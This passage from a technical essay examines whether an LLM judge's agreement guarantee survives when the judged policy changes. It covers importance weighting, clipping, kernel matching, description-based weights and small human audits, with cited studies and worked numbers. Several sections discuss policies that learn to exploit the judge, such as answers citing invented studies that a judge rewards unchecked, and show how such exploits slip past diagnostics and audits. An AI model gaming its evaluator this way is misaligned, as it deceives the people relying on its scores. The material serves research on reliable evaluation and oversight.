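The check is also coarse. With best-of-64, chance alone can easily bring the average of 500 weights down to 0.75. If the missing region held only 5 percent of the new outputs, the average would fall by about 0.05, which is easy to mistake for noise. That region could still add almost five percentage points to the disagreement rate, about half of the 10 percent that the developer's 90 percent target allows.

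Weighted conformal prediction handles the constructed case correctly because it also uses the weight of the output being judged. The calibration weights sum to 250, so the judge must abstain on any output whose weight exceeds 250/9, or about 28, which includes every output in the region. Rescaling the weights doesn't change this, as long as the developer applies the same factor to the new output's weight. Rejection sampling is safe only if the developer knows that the true maximum weight is 5,000, and it then discards almost all the labels. A developer who took the largest observed weight as the maximum would keep all 500 labels and could certify a judge that is wrong about nearly half of the region.

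### An experiment with five policies

Landesberg and Narayan found a similar pattern with real language models in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. They took 5,000 opening prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots, and kept the 4,961 for which they had usable token probabilities. Five policies answered every prompt:

- a base policy, Llama 3.3 70B with an ordinary system prompt, which served as the calibration policy
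- a clone with the same model and prompt but a different random seed
- the same model with a modified system prompt
- a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B
- an unhelpful policy, instructed to confuse and mislead the user.

The researchers did not truncate the sampling, so the base policy could in principle have written any of these answers. Whatever its sampled answers lacked had a low but nonzero probability.

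The judge, GPT-4.1-nano, scored each answer from 0 to 100. GPT-5 scored the same answers with the same instructions, as a substitute for human raters, at about 16 times the cost. Using a sample of the base policy's answers, the researchers fitted a curve that predicts the GPT-5 score from the judge's score.

They then estimated each policy's average quality in two main ways. The weighted method uses only the base policy's answers and weights each one by how much more likely the other policy is than the base policy to write it. The direct method has each policy write its own answers and averages their converted judge scores. Across 1,250 runs per method, with varying sample sizes and shares of GPT-5 labels, the researchers counted how often each method ranked two policies correctly.

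With raw weights, the weighted method ordered only 38 percent of pairs correctly, which is worse than chance. This was unsurprising because the effective sample size was below 1 percent of the answers for the three policies that differed from the base.

The researchers then stabilized the weights by replacing each one with a smoother value that depends only on the judge's score for the answer, and mixed several such versions to reduce variance. Effective sample size rose above 80 percent for all three policies, but the method still ordered only 47 percent of pairs correctly. The direct method, with a curve that also accounted for answer length, reached 94 percent.

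Combining the two methods did not help. Without the length adjustment, the direct method ordered 91.8 percent of pairs correctly. Adding a correction reduced this to 78.3 percent with raw weights and 90.9 percent with stabilized weights.

### Why stabilizing the weights did not help

The high effective sample size is less impressive than it looks because the procedure limits the variance of the weights to 1 by default. The weights average one, so their effective sample size is the number of cases divided by one plus this variance. It therefore cannot fall below 50 percent of the number of cases, whatever the data contain. Landesberg and Narayan suggest 30 percent as a minimum for trusting a weighted estimate, so weights stabilized this way would always pass.

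Stabilizing the weights also removes most of the reweighting. For the modified prompt, an effective sample size of 95.4 percent means the weights have a standard deviation of only 0.22 around a mean of one, so the weighted average mostly estimates the base policy's quality.

For example, the paper puts the unhelpful policy's quality at about 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.75 for the other policies. The unhelpful policy's stabilized weights have a standard deviation of 0.43, and scores between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5. The weighted average can therefore differ from the unweighted one by at most the product of these standard deviations, about 0.21, so no assignment of these weights to answers could have reproduced the drop of 0.27.

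This also explains why the stabilized estimates had small errors but ranked the policies so badly. Their typical error, excluding the unhelpful policy, was 0.025, about the same as the direct method's. The remaining policies were close in quality to the base policy, so estimates that stayed near the base policy's score were nearly right for each of them but useless for telling them apart. The width of the 95 percent confidence intervals was a warning, because it led them to contain the true value 99 percent of the time.

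### The precision floor

Landesberg and Narayan explain the failure differently, by a lower limit on the standard error that they call *coverage-limited efficiency*. Take any region of outputs that the new policy produces with probability α and the calibration policy with probability β. The calibration policy's outputs in that region have an average weight of α/β. An average of squares is at least the square of the average, so the region adds at least β · (α/β)², or α²/β, to the average squared weight. If readers' labels for the same output vary with a standard deviation of at least σ, the standard error of a weighted average of n labels is at least

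σ · α/√(βn) · √(1 + χ²)

where χ² is zero if all weights in the region are equal and increases as they become more uneven. Fresh labels from the new policy with the same noise would have a standard error of σ/√n. The remaining factor, α/√β · √(1 + χ²), shows how much precision the developer loses by reusing old labels.

In the constructed case, α is 0.5 and β is 0.0001, so the factor is at least 50. Precision grows with the square root of the number of labels, so 500 old labels give no more precision than 500/50², or 0.2, new labels. This matches the population effective sample size, but the 500 observed weights do not reveal it.

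To apply this to a real policy, the developer has to choose a region. Landesberg and Narayan use the outputs that are typical of the new policy, as defined in their simulation, so α is 0.9. The share of calibration outputs in this region, which they call *target-typicality coverage*, estimates β. They advise against relying on old outputs if this share is below 70 percent, a threshold they chose for detecting quality differences of about 0.02 with 5,000 prompts.

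| Policy | Effective sample size, raw | Effective sample size, stabilized | Target-typicality coverage | Loss-of-precision factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% | 1.9 |
| Modified prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% | 60.5 |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% | 23.8 |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% | 37.6 |

Only the clone passes the 70 percent test. Among the other three policies, the modified prompt has the highest coverage but also the largest loss of precision. Low coverage alone, the α/√β part of the formula, accounts for a factor of only 1.3 to 2.1 for these policies. The rest of the loss must come from uneven weights inside the typical region.

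If the published factors follow the formula, the typical region contained the equivalent of about one equally weighted answer for the modified prompt, three for the unhelpful policy and seven for the larger model. For the modified prompt, the raw effective sample size of the whole set was about 30, so even before stabilization, the overall figure overstated the evidence about the answers that mattered most.

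The paper's conclusions tend to overlook two limits of the floor. First, its proof covers only averages that use the true weights. An estimate that uses stabilized weights can have a standard error below the floor in exchange for some bias. The claim that stabilization cannot overcome the floor is therefore too strong as a statement about standard error, although the ranking results suggest that the bias was just as harmful. Second, the floor depends on σ, the variation in labels for the same text. If all readers would give an output the same label, σ is zero and the formula sets no minimum standard error, even though missing a region would do as much damage as before.

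### Faulty probabilities or missing overlap?

The clone is the same policy as the base, so every weight should be one and the effective sample size should be 100 percent, but it was 26 percent. Target-typicality coverage was 80 percent when it should have been 90. The token probabilities must have contained substantial errors. Landesberg and Narayan suspect tokenization mismatches and small inconsistencies in the hosting service's calculations, which add up over a long answer.

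These errors affect every weight in the experiment, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot cleanly separate this problem from missing overlap. They argue that both played a part, since stabilizing the weights should have improved the rankings more if faulty probabilities were the only problem. This argument is not very convincing, because nearly equal weights would rank policies badly whatever the original problem was.

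Their simulation of increasingly long texts is better evidence. The weighted method failed there for medium and large shifts even with exact weights, while the direct method's error stayed near 0.01 at every length. But an output's quality in that simulation depended only on its first token, so weights for that token alone would have been enough to correct the average. The failure therefore came from weighting complete texts, not from a lack of relevant labels.

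The comparison with the direct method also needs care, because that method had new answers from each policy and the weighted method did not. The direct method also assumed that the curve fitted to the base policy's answers held for the other policies, and an audit with fresh labels showed that it did not hold for the unhelpful policy. The direct method's 94 percent is a good reason to generate new outputs when possible, but it doesn't show that judge scores can be trusted on every new output.

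For the developer with 500 human labels, the study is also indirect evidence in other ways. It estimated average quality, whereas an agreement guarantee needs a threshold for individual verdicts, and a weighted threshold can change with the weight of the output being judged. The study used GPT-5 in place of human readers, and GPT-5 may share some of the smaller judge's preferences. None of the five policies was trained on the judge's scores. Such training might produce answers that mislead the judge more effectively, but light training could also leave much better overlap than switching to a different model does.

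Weighting can still be informative on data from the same site. In *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift*, Shi, Liu and Zhou (2026) studied a score trained on the preferences of AI judges. They used 2,816 Chatbot Arena conversations with human labels to estimate how well the score would predict human preferences in 1,499 later conversations, after the mix of chatbots had changed. They computed weights from numerical summaries of the texts and some metadata, and combined these weights with a model of human preferences.

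They estimated that the score would rank a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one 84.8 percent of the time, with an interval from 81.4 to 88.1 percent. When they later revealed the human preferences, two closely related scores did so 81.0 and 81.2 percent of the time. The estimate and the later figures measure slightly different quantities, so the small gap isn't necessarily an error. The result shows that weighting on summaries can be useful when the population of ordinary chatbots changes gradually.

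In simulations with exact weights, however, Shi and colleagues found that the 95 percent intervals from a simpler weighted estimate contained the true value only 88 percent of the time on average. Weighting is not the only cause of this shortfall, because the method also does not account for uncertainty in the score it evaluates.

### Comparing the diagnostics

The next table applies each diagnostic to the constructed case, assuming that the 500 labels miss the region.

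| Diagnostic | Result in the constructed case | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size | 500 of 500 | A few observed cases that dominate | Any region without an observed case |
| Average weight before rescaling | 0.5 | A large share of new outputs without similar cases | Small gaps |
| Largest weight's share of the total | 0.2% | One observed case that dominates | Any region without an observed case |
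| Tail index | Infinite | Observed weights that suggest much larger ones | A region whose weights are far above all the others |
| Target-typicality coverage | At least 80% | Old outputs that are untypical of the new policy | New outputs that are rare under the old policy |
| Weights of unlabelled new outputs | Half are 5,000 | New outputs that are rare under the old policy | Very rare outputs with extreme weights |

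Chatterjee and Diaconis propose checking the largest weight's share of the total weight instead of the estimated variance, with 1 percent as a possible limit. In the coin-tossing example, this check correctly showed that the sample was too small. They prove that the share must be small whenever the weighted average is accurate, but their missed-region example shows that it can also be small when the average is inaccurate.

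However, their diagnostic is the expected share over repeated samples, not the share in a single sample. In the constructed case, the expected share is 4.8 percent, which fails the test. Repeated sampling requires more outputs from the calibration policy and their weights, but no human labels. With 31 samples of 500 outputs each, the number they used in one example, the chance of drawing at least one output from the region is about 79 percent.

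The tail index describes how quickly very large weights become rare. The probability of a weight above x falls roughly as x to the power of minus the index, so an index below 2 implies infinite variance. Landesberg and Narayan estimate it from the top few percent of the observed weights. For the three policies that differed from the base, the raw weights had indices between 0.13 and 0.56. True weights cannot have an index below 1, because their average would then be infinite instead of one, so these low values were a clear warning of faulty probabilities or too small a sample. After stabilization, the index was above 10 for every policy and no longer showed the problem.

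Target-typicality coverage also fails to reveal the missing data in the constructed case, which is a more serious problem because that is its purpose. The typical region leaves out 10 percent of the new outputs. Even if all of these lie outside the missed region, the typical region still includes four fifths of the new outputs outside the missed region. The calibration policy writes outputs outside the missed region in the same proportions as the new policy, so the coverage is at least 80 percent and passes the 70 percent test. High coverage means that most of the calibration policy's outputs look normal for the new policy, but the developer also needs to know whether the calibration policy would have written the new outputs.

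The most direct check is to sample outputs from the new policy and compute their weights, which again needs no human labels. In the constructed case, about half of these outputs would have a weight of 5,000. Dividing 500 by the average weight estimates the population effective sample size. A small sample can still overestimate it when a few outputs have extreme weights. For the tilted policy at 3.17 nats, 100 new outputs would more often than not include none of the 0.6 percent that account for half of the average.

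All six diagnostics require token probabilities, and all but target-typicality coverage require them from both models. Landesberg and Narayan report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered no way to compute the probability of a given answer for their chat models, and that only one hosting service they found for open models computed it reliably. Developers without that access have to estimate the weights another way. Those who have it can first run a clone of the calibration policy, as the study did, to check how reliable the probabilities are.

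## Whether estimated, clipped or simplified weights solve the problem

Developers who lack reliable token probabilities can sample outputs from both policies and estimate the weights from the samples. They can also choose rougher weights by capping the largest ones, dropping new outputs that resemble nothing in the old data, or weighting a short description of each output instead of its text. These methods stabilize the weights, but whether they restore the judge's guarantee depends on their assumptions about unlabeled outputs.

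### Estimating weights with a classifier

The developer mixes equal numbers of old and new outputs and trains a classifier to guess which policy wrote each one. This needs no human labels. If the classifier gives an output x a probability c(x) of being new, the estimated weight is

w(x) = c(x) / (1 − c(x))

In the example of plain and elaborate answers, five of every seven elaborate answers in the mixture are new, so c is 5/7 and the weight is 2.5, which is correct. (With unequal samples, the developer also multiplies by the number of old outputs divided by the number of new ones.)

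When the classifier is nearly certain that an output is new, a small error in its probability can greatly change the weight. A probability of 0.99 gives a weight of 99, and 0.999 gives 999. To tell these apart, the classifier has to learn whether one in a hundred such outputs is old or one in a thousand. Suppose 30 percent of new outputs fall in a region where the true weight is either 300 or 3,000. Among 500 old outputs, the expected number in that region is then 0.5 or 0.05, so the sample will often contain none in either case.

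Unlabelled outputs are easy to collect, though. With 100,000 old outputs, the expected numbers are 100 and 10, which a classifier can distinguish. A developer can therefore estimate the weight more accurately, but the 500 labelled cases will probably still include none from the region.

Weighting can also have no effect when the old and new questions are almost perfectly separable. Afrin and Shihab tested whether a correction to a judge's stated probabilities carries over from one task to another, such as from mathematics to coding. They fitted each correction on 24 labelled cases and estimated weights with a classifier that used the words and word pairs in the questions. In the median transfer, the classifier rated every new question as more likely to come from the new task than any old question. After they capped the highest weights and rescaled the rest, the effective sample size was 23.9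 out of 24. The old questions all looked about equally unlike the new ones, so they got nearly the same weight, and the weighted correction performed the same as the unweighted one.

Afrin and Shihab interpret this as a lack of overlap in the words they measured. That is plausible for mathematics and code, but the perfect separation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the classifier assigned weights to the same questions it was trained on. With 40 short texts and many more word features than texts, it could probably have separated two random halves of a single task.

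*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives conditions under which estimated weights work. The true ratio must have the form that the classifier assumes, such as a logistic function of a fixed list of features, and the average squared weight must be finite. The error in the coverage probability then shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, as it would with exact weights. Errors in the weights matter only to the extent that they are related to the scores that set the threshold. For example, if the classifier misestimates how much more often the new policy opens with a greeting, this does no harm as long as greetings have no bearing on whether the judge agrees with people.

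Estimated weights can work better than the true ones. In Pournaderi's example of a bell curve whose mean shifts, coverage varies less between calibration sets if the developer fits the weights on the calibration outputs themselves and has more unlabelled new outputs than calibration cases. The fitted weights then correct some of the chance imbalance in the calibration set. Fitting the weights on separate old outputs always adds variance.

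Developers often estimate a threshold's uncertainty with a *bootstrap*, drawing new calibration sets from the old one with replacement and recomputing the threshold each time. A common shortcut is to keep the estimated weights fixed in every round, which leaves out the added variance from errors in the weights. If the true standard deviation is 1.5 times the estimate from this bootstrap, then by Pournaderi's formula a safety margin designed to fail for 10 percent of calibration sets fails for about 20 percent. Developers can correct this by refitting the classifier in every round.

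All these results describe what happens as the number of labels grows, so they give no guarantee for a developer with 500 labels. They also don't reduce the average squared weight, which is 32 for best-of-64 however well the developer estimates the individual weights.

### Capping the largest weights

When the average squared weight is infinite, the error shrinks more slowly as labels are added. In one case that Pournaderi analyzes, halving the error takes roughly eight times as many labels instead of four. To remedy this, the developer can clip the weights by choosing a limit B and replacing every larger weight with B, so that no single case can dominate.

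Clipped weights no longer represent the whole new distribution. The part they lose is

Δ = 1 − average of min(w(x), B)

where the average is over the old policy's outputs. Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, prove that clipping can lower the coverage probability by at most Δ, apart from estimation error. They therefore raise the target by Δ plus a margin for that error. With a 90 percent target and a Δ of 0.025, the developer would aim for at least 92.5 percent.

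They also apply the limit B while estimating the weights. They start from a standard method that chooses weights to be small on a sample of old outputs and large on a sample of new ones. If a region contains new outputs but no old ones, there are no old outputs to keep the weight small, so the estimate can grow without bound unless it is clipped at B.

Clipping works well when very large weights account for little of the new distribution. In one of Wang and Goel's examples, the average squared weight is infinite, but Δ is 1/(4B), so clipping at B = 10 weakens the guarantee by only 2.5 percentage points.

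Clipping is harder to use for optimized outputs. If Δ reaches 10 percentage points, the target rises to 100 percent and the judge has to abstain on everything. For best-of-64, Δ stays below that level only if the limit is at least 38, and even unclipped weights never exceed 64. A limit of 40 still raises the target to about 98 percent. The policy tilted to 3.17 nats would need a limit of about 270, and one case with that weight could still account for a third of the evidence.

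Wang and Goel's method in effect turns the average-weight check into a correction. In the constructed case from the previous section, where the labels cover only half of the new policy's outputs, the average clipped weight is 0.5. This raises the target far above 100 percent, so the method correctly returns every label.

The judge still gives verdicts on outputs whose weights the developer clips, using the same threshold as for all other outputs. The guarantee holds even if the judge is wrong on all of the part lost to clipping, because it requires fewer errors elsewhere. A user who reads a verdict on one of these outputs sees no sign that the calibration data hardly support it. Wang and Goel suggest, as future work, confining the correction to an identified group of outputs.

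The added assumption is that the true ratio belongs to the family of functions the developer fits. If it doesn't, the guaranteed coverage falls by 2√(2Δ_R), where Δ_R measures the misfit. A misfit of 0.00125 lowers a 90 percent guarantee to 80 percent, and Wang and Goel note that a developer cannot estimate Δ_R.

A test of the method used photographs from wildlife cameras, with 20 locations for calibration, 20 others for testing and an 80 percent target. Over 30 trials, unweighted conformal prediction fell well short of the target on average. Clipped weighting stayed near it and varied less between trials than the alternatives. But clipped weighting also fell significantly short with limits of 40 and 80, so the result depends on choosing a low enough limit. A low limit is feasible when cameras differ in lighting and location, but the calculation for best-of-64 shows that no low limit is available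 there.

### Leaving out outputs without counterparts

Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026), in *KMM-CP*, use *kernel mean matching* to handle outputs that lack overlap, rather than estimating a ratio directly. They choose capped weights for the calibration cases so that the weighted cases match the new ones on average over a rich set of features. A selective version also chooses which new cases to match, subject to keeping a minimum share, then discards the others and recomputes the weights for those that remain.

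The experiments concern molecules, not judges. The researchers held out the 15 percent of molecules that were farthest from the center of each dataset and tried to predict properties such as toxicity. They measured the average gap between actual and target coverage, for targets from 50 to 90 percent:

| Dataset | No weighting | Classifier weights | Kernel matching, all molecules | Kernel matching, selected half |
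|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tox21 (toxicity) | 40.9 points | 7.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| HIV (antiviral activity) | 18.5 | 29.7 | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| BBB-Martins (entry to the brain) | 42.4 | 39.6 | 31.9 | 21.3 |

On the HIV data, classifier weights made the results worse. Kernel matching reduced the gap on all three datasets, and selection reduced it further. However, the selection results in the last column have an advantage because they cover only the 50 percent of molecules that were easiest to match, a share the researchers fixed for every dataset. On BBB-Martins, even that half missed the target by 21 points on average, presumably because far fewer than half of the molecules had good counterparts.

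The discarded cases get no prediction set, and the coverage result applies only to the cases kept. A judge would therefore abstain on half of the outputs, mainly those least like the old policy's. Abstaining is more honest than giving those outputs an unsupported verdict, but it is also what the judge has to do according to the argument.

The method's error bound is also too loose to certify coverage at this scale. With 500 effective cases and a 10 percent chance of failure, the term for random variation alone allows coverage to be off by 27 percentage points. The bound is still useful because it shows that a developer has to control both the mismatch between distributions and the concentration of the weights.

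*KMM-CP* and the clipping method also omit a safeguard used by Tibshirani and colleagues, who place the new output's own weight at infinity, which forces abstention when that weight is too large. Both methods compute one threshold from the calibration cases alone, so an extreme new output doesn't trigger abstention by itself.

### Weighting a description instead of the text

Importance weighting can still work when the raw data do not overlap, if the features that matter for judging do. Park and colleagues relied on this in 2021 when they successfully tested their method on images under support shift. They also put an interval around each estimated weight and used the worst case within the intervals. Their theory provides such intervals if the two distributions are smooth enough.

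The photographs altered to mislead a classifier are the closest early parallel to outputs that exploit a judge. But the researchers could train on unlabelled examples, and the set of alterations was fixed. A policy in training can keep finding new ways to mislead the judge after the developer has chosen the features.

Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration*, apply the idea to judges. Their method, Robust Weighted Conformal Inference (RoWCI), converts each case into a short structured description meant to explain the judge's errors, then computes the weights from these descriptions. They argue that full texts contain too much irrelevant information for reliable weighting, and they prove that the method restores the coverage guarantee if the guarantee's conditions hold for the descriptions. In their experiments, RoWCI kept coverage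 closer to the target than other calibration methods did when the judged model, the response policy or the topic changed. This is direct evidence that suitable features can help with ordinary changes of policy.

*Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) uses RoWCI during policy optimization. The policy generates several answers to each prompt, and the training method compares them. A separate judge model turns each answer into a description, from which a small scoring model predicts the answer's reward. The scoring model's calibration errors come from labelled answers that the policy generated before the unlabelled training began, and they stay fixed. At every training step, the current policy generates new answers, a classifier compares their descriptions with those of the calibration answers, and the weights change accordingly. Each new answer then gets an interval for its reward, and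 comparisons between answers with wide intervals count for less.

On a synthetic task, GPT-2-small learned to pick the best of several candidates. The intervals contained the true reward 92.6 to 94.4 percent of the time, depending on the training method, against a target of 90 percent. This is encouraging for weights that follow a changing policy, but the figures are averages over the whole of training, so they could hide a decline towards the end. All eight methods used the same weighted intervals, so the comparison does not measure how much the weights contributed. The optimization was also not very successful, as the best method picked the top candidate in only 39.4 percent of tests.

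For the real benchmarks, the main results measure accuracy, not coverage. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on labelled mathematics problems and unlabelled questions from other subjects. It averaged 42.7 percent on mathematics benchmarks and 56.6 percent on others, compared with 40.6 and 52.9 percent for the strongest competing method that also used few labels. These gains are little evidence of whether the guarantee held, because intervals can be useful for training even if they miss the true reward too often.

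### Reweighting known groups

A still coarser description is a short list of groups, such as types of task. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *CS-WCP*, estimate each group's share of the old and new cases from unlabelled samples. They put a confidence interval around each share, compute a weighted prediction set for every combination of shares within the intervals, and return all the labels that appear in any of these sets. A formula avoids having to try each combination. The coverage probability is at least

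1 − α − δ − τ − κ

where δ is the chance that the intervals miss the true shares. The term τ measures how much the mix of outputs changes within the groups, and κ measures how much the labels change for identical inputs. The developer sets δ in advance, but unlabelled data cannot put an upper limit on τ or κ.

Shihab and Afrin first tested 336 artificial shifts in which only the group shares changed and no weight exceeded 3. With a 90 percent target, weighting raised average coverage from 95.4 to 97.3 percent and reduced the number of shifts with coverage below 90 percent from 44 to 13. Raising the unweighted method's target to 92.5 percent left only 16 such shifts, with sets about as large as the weighted method's. Most of the improvement therefore came from being more cautious, though the weighted method bases its caution on the uncertainty in the shares.

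Across 336 transfers between real tasks, weighting with three groups that an algorithm had found in the texts raised average coverage from 88.2 to 96.2 percent. But the average set contained 1.87 of the two possible labels. If no set was empty, the judge gave a definite verdict, meaning a single label, in only about 13 percent of cases, compared with 39 percent before weighting. On the same assumption, about 29 percent of those verdicts were wrong, compared with 30 percent before, so coverage improved because the judge abstained more.

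There is also a proven limit for methods that assume nothing about the new labels. With two possible labels and a 90 percent target, the sets they return must contain at least 1.8 labels on average. A rule that ignores the case can achieve this by returning both labels 80 percent of the time and picking one at random otherwise. To meet the target with smaller sets, a method must either assume something about how people label the new outputs or use labels on those outputs.

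### Two answers with the same description

The weight of a description is the average weight of all the old outputs that share it. Averaging makes extreme weights milder, which is how a coarser description restores overlap. The price is a stronger invariance assumption. Let e(x) be the chance that the judge misjudges output x. For outputs with description z, reweighting gets the error rate wrong by

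Σ [q(x | z) − p(x | z)] · e(x)

where q(x | z) and p(x | z) are the shares of x among new and old outputs with that description. The sum is zero if the mix of outputs behind the description stays the same, or if the judge is equally reliable on all of them.

Suppose two answers to a medical question are both long and fluent, both cite two studies, and the judge rates both with a confidence of 0.95. One is correct and cites real studies. The other cites invented studies, because the judge rewards citations without checking them and training has reinforced this exploit. If the description records only length, fluency, the presence of citations and the judge's confidence, it is identical for both answers, so RoWCI would give them the same weight and the same interval. In a training example that Lee and colleagues publish, six of eight answers to one prompt received the same interval. All six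 were correct, but an exploit with the same description would have received that interval too.

Suppose 10 percent of the old outputs and 60 percent of the new ones fit this description. Outputs that fit then get a weight of 6 and all others a weight of 0.44, which gives an adequate effective sample size of 132 out of 500. The judge misjudges 5 percent of the old outputs, whether or not they fit the description. But 40 percent of the new outputs that fit contain invented studies, and the judge misjudges all of those, along with 5 percent of the other new outputs. The weighted estimate of the disagreement rate is 5 percent, while the true rate is 27.8 percent.

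The developer could add "the studies exist" to the description. This separates the two answers, but if the old policy almost never invented studies, the exploits now form a group with a very large weight and probably no labelled cases. The judge has to abstain on this group, which makes up 24 percent of the new outputs. With the coarser description, the same 24 percent is τ in Shihab and Afrin's bound and lowers the coverage guarantee from 90 to at most 66 percent. The choice of description determines whether overlap or invariance fails, but neither description provides a label for an invented study.

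The developer may also not know to add that feature. A description designed from the judge's past errors covers the kinds of mistake people have already noticed, but training on the judge's scores favors any mistake that raises the score, including kinds nobody has described yet.

### When simplified weights can work

Reweighting is easier to defend for some forms of optimization. In best-of-n sampling, an answer's weight depends only on how its score ranks among the old policy's answers to the same prompt, so the mix of answers at each rank stays the same. If invented studies account for 40 percent of the new answers at some rank, they also accounted for 40 percent of the old ones, and the labelled answers at that rank will include them. Describing answers by rank alone therefore satisfies the invariance assumption exactly. For the ideal tilted policy, describing them by prompt and reward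 does the same. The remaining problem is the shortage of labels at high scores, which is manageable for best-of-16 when the judge scores answers one at a time.

Training may not preserve these proportions. A training step changes the probabilities of many outputs at once, so among answers with equal scores, a model that learns to invent studies may do so much more often than the old policy did. But if the causes of the judge's errors are known and stable, such as a preference for longer answers, a description of the outputs that records those causes can work. Pournaderi's finding that unrelated weight errors do no damage supports leaving harmless changes in wording out of the description.

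Another approach uses no weights. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* corrects the judge's approval rate using its *sensitivity* (the share of good answers it approves) and *specificity* (the share of bad answers it rejects), and describes the correction as unbiased under distribution shift. Suppose sensitivity is 90 percent, specificity is 80 percent, and 60 percent of the new answers are good. The judge approves 62 percent of the answers, and the correction recovers the true share of 60 percent. This works however much the share of good answers changes.

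The correction requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity to stay the same, but exploits lower the specificity. If specificity falls to 40 percent, the judge approves 78 percent of answers, and the correction, still using the old rates, estimates that 83 percent are good. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, sharing one calibration between two models sometimes made the worse one look better, with high apparent confidence. The correction also estimates only an average, so the developer cannot use it to decide which individual verdicts to accept.

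### What unlabelled outputs can reveal

Reweighting can fail because of too little overlap, a badly estimated ratio, too few cases or a change in how labels relate to outputs. Afrin and Shihab built artificial shifts from real judge records to tell these causes apart. They measured the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the judge's stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better.

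One shift had good overlap and was designed to make an unweighted correction fail. Estimated weights lowered the score from 0.324 to 0.256, about the same as exact weights (0.257). This showed that the weighting procedure worked, so its failure between real tasks needed another explanation. Another shift kept the distribution of the judge's scores fixed but reversed the relation between score and correctness. All methods, including the one with exact weights, then scored about 0.31.

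Without new labels, a developer can still test the weighting procedure on artificial shifts made from the old labelled data. A classifier can test whether old and new outputs overlap in the chosen features, and whether outputs with the same features are otherwise alike. If they aren't, the difference may be harmless or an exploit. None of these checks would detect the reversed relation between scores and labels, because the scores looked the same before and after the reversal.

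Afrin and Shihab also tried using 16 labels from the new task to fit the correction. Their abstract reports that this correction made the judge's probabilities worse in 9 percent of transfers, compared with 34 percent for one fitted on the old task, but the two corrections were of different types. Within each type, the new labels reduced the figure from 13 to 9 percent and from 34 to 12 percent. The new labels therefore helped where weighting the old ones had changed nothing, although each task had only 40 questions and the outcomes came from automatic scoring rules instead of human readers. Sixteen labels are still too few for an agreement guarantee, since the exact binomial test needs at least 22 to certify 90 percent.

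## What can supply the missing evidence

The most direct way to find out whether a judge works on new outputs is to have people label some of them. A developer who can't wait for those labels can instead limit how far the new policy moves from the outputs people have already labelled.

### Auditing the judge on new outputs

Landesberg and Narayan propose a small audit for each new policy, and suggest labelling a random sample of 50 to 200 of its answers. For each answer, the developer subtracts the quality predicted by the base policy's curve from the labelled quality, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The average difference estimates how far off the judge is on the policy's average quality, and a t-test checks whether that difference is further from zero than chance would explain.

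If the new policy passes, the developer keeps using the curve. If it fails, the developer either refits the curve with labels from that policy or stops reporting the policy's absolute quality.

Three of the four audited policies passed: the clone, the modified prompt and the larger model. The deliberately unhelpful policy failed because the curve overstated its quality by 0.31 on average. GPT-5 supplied the labels, at a labelling rate of 25 percent, so the result doesn't show directly how well 50 labels would work. But an error this large is easy to detect. If the individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, their average over 50 labels has a standard error of about 0.03.

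The published figures for the unhelpful policy are not quite consistent. The paper gives 0.48 as its quality after correction, which would put the uncorrected estimate at 0.79, above the other policies' 0.75. Yet it reports that the policy's rank was correct without the correction. Perhaps 0.48 is the uncorrected estimate and the true figure is about 0.17, but the policy fails the audit in either case.

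In a separate test on programming problems, GPT-4o-mini scored its own programs and overstated their quality by 0.065, with unit tests as the ground truth. The case is useful because nobody had designed the policy to be bad. The researchers advise against letting a model judge itself without an audit.

### What a passed audit leaves open

In the t-test, a lack of evidence of bias counts as a pass. With the same standard deviation of 0.2 and a 5 percent significance level, the test would detect a bias of 0.08 about 80 percent of the time with 50 labels, and a bias of 0.04 about as often with 200. It would often miss smaller biases, including ones as large as the quality differences of about 0.02 that Landesberg and Narayan want to detect.

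The binomial test in *Trust or Escalate* requires the judge to abstain unless there is enough evidence that it agrees with people, which takes at least 22 accepted cases. A developer who wants an agreement guarantee should therefore rerun that test on the new labels. A judge that accepts every case and agrees with people 95 percent of the time would pass at the 90 percent target about 62 percent of the time with 100 new labels and about 92 percent of the time with 200.

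Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. Suppose 24 percent of a policy's answers cite invented studies. If the judge overrates those answers by 0.2 and underrates the rest by 0.063, its average error is about zero. The paper suggests separate audits for subgroups and for ten bands of the judge's score, which would catch more of these errors. But 200 labels spread over ten bands leave only 20 in each.

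A rare error at the top of the scale matters most if the developer selects outputs by their scores. Suppose the judge overrates only the top 1 percent of answers, by 0.3. This raises the average score by 0.003, and an audit of 200 answers would include about two from that group. If the developer then switches to best-of-64 sampling with the same scores, 47 percent of the winners come from the top 1 percent, and the winners' scores are 0.14 too high on average. The audit has to sample outputs after selection, because those are the ones the judge will score.

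Comparing many policies creates a similar problem. The policy with the best estimate is more likely than the others to have an estimate that is too high, so the developer should label a new sample of that policy's outputs.

New labels are only as reliable as the people or models who provide them. A reader who doesn't check citations will approve the same invented studies as the judge, so the audit will show no disagreement between them.

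### Fresh labels compared with reweighting

How many old labels would it take to replace 200 new ones? The table divides 200 by the usable fraction of the calibration data.

| How the new policy differs | Old labels worth about 200 new ones |
|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 460 |
| Best-of-16 | 1,650 |
| Best-of-64 | 6,450 |
| Tilting at the same KL as best-of-64 | 114,000 |
| Half its outputs come from a region the old policy reaches once in 10,000 | 500,000 |
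| The outputs are impossible under the old policy | No number is enough |

These figures are approximate because they rely on effective sample size. The exp(KL) theorem suggests that tilting might need fewer labels, but using the labels in a proof can require more. For example, rejection sampling would need 12,800 old labels to retain 200 for best-of-64.

For best-of-4, a developer who already has 500 labels has little reason to buy more, provided the judge scores answers one at a time. For best-of-64, labelling 200 winners is much cheaper than labelling thousands more ordinary answers, because people only have to read the winner from each set of 64 attempts.

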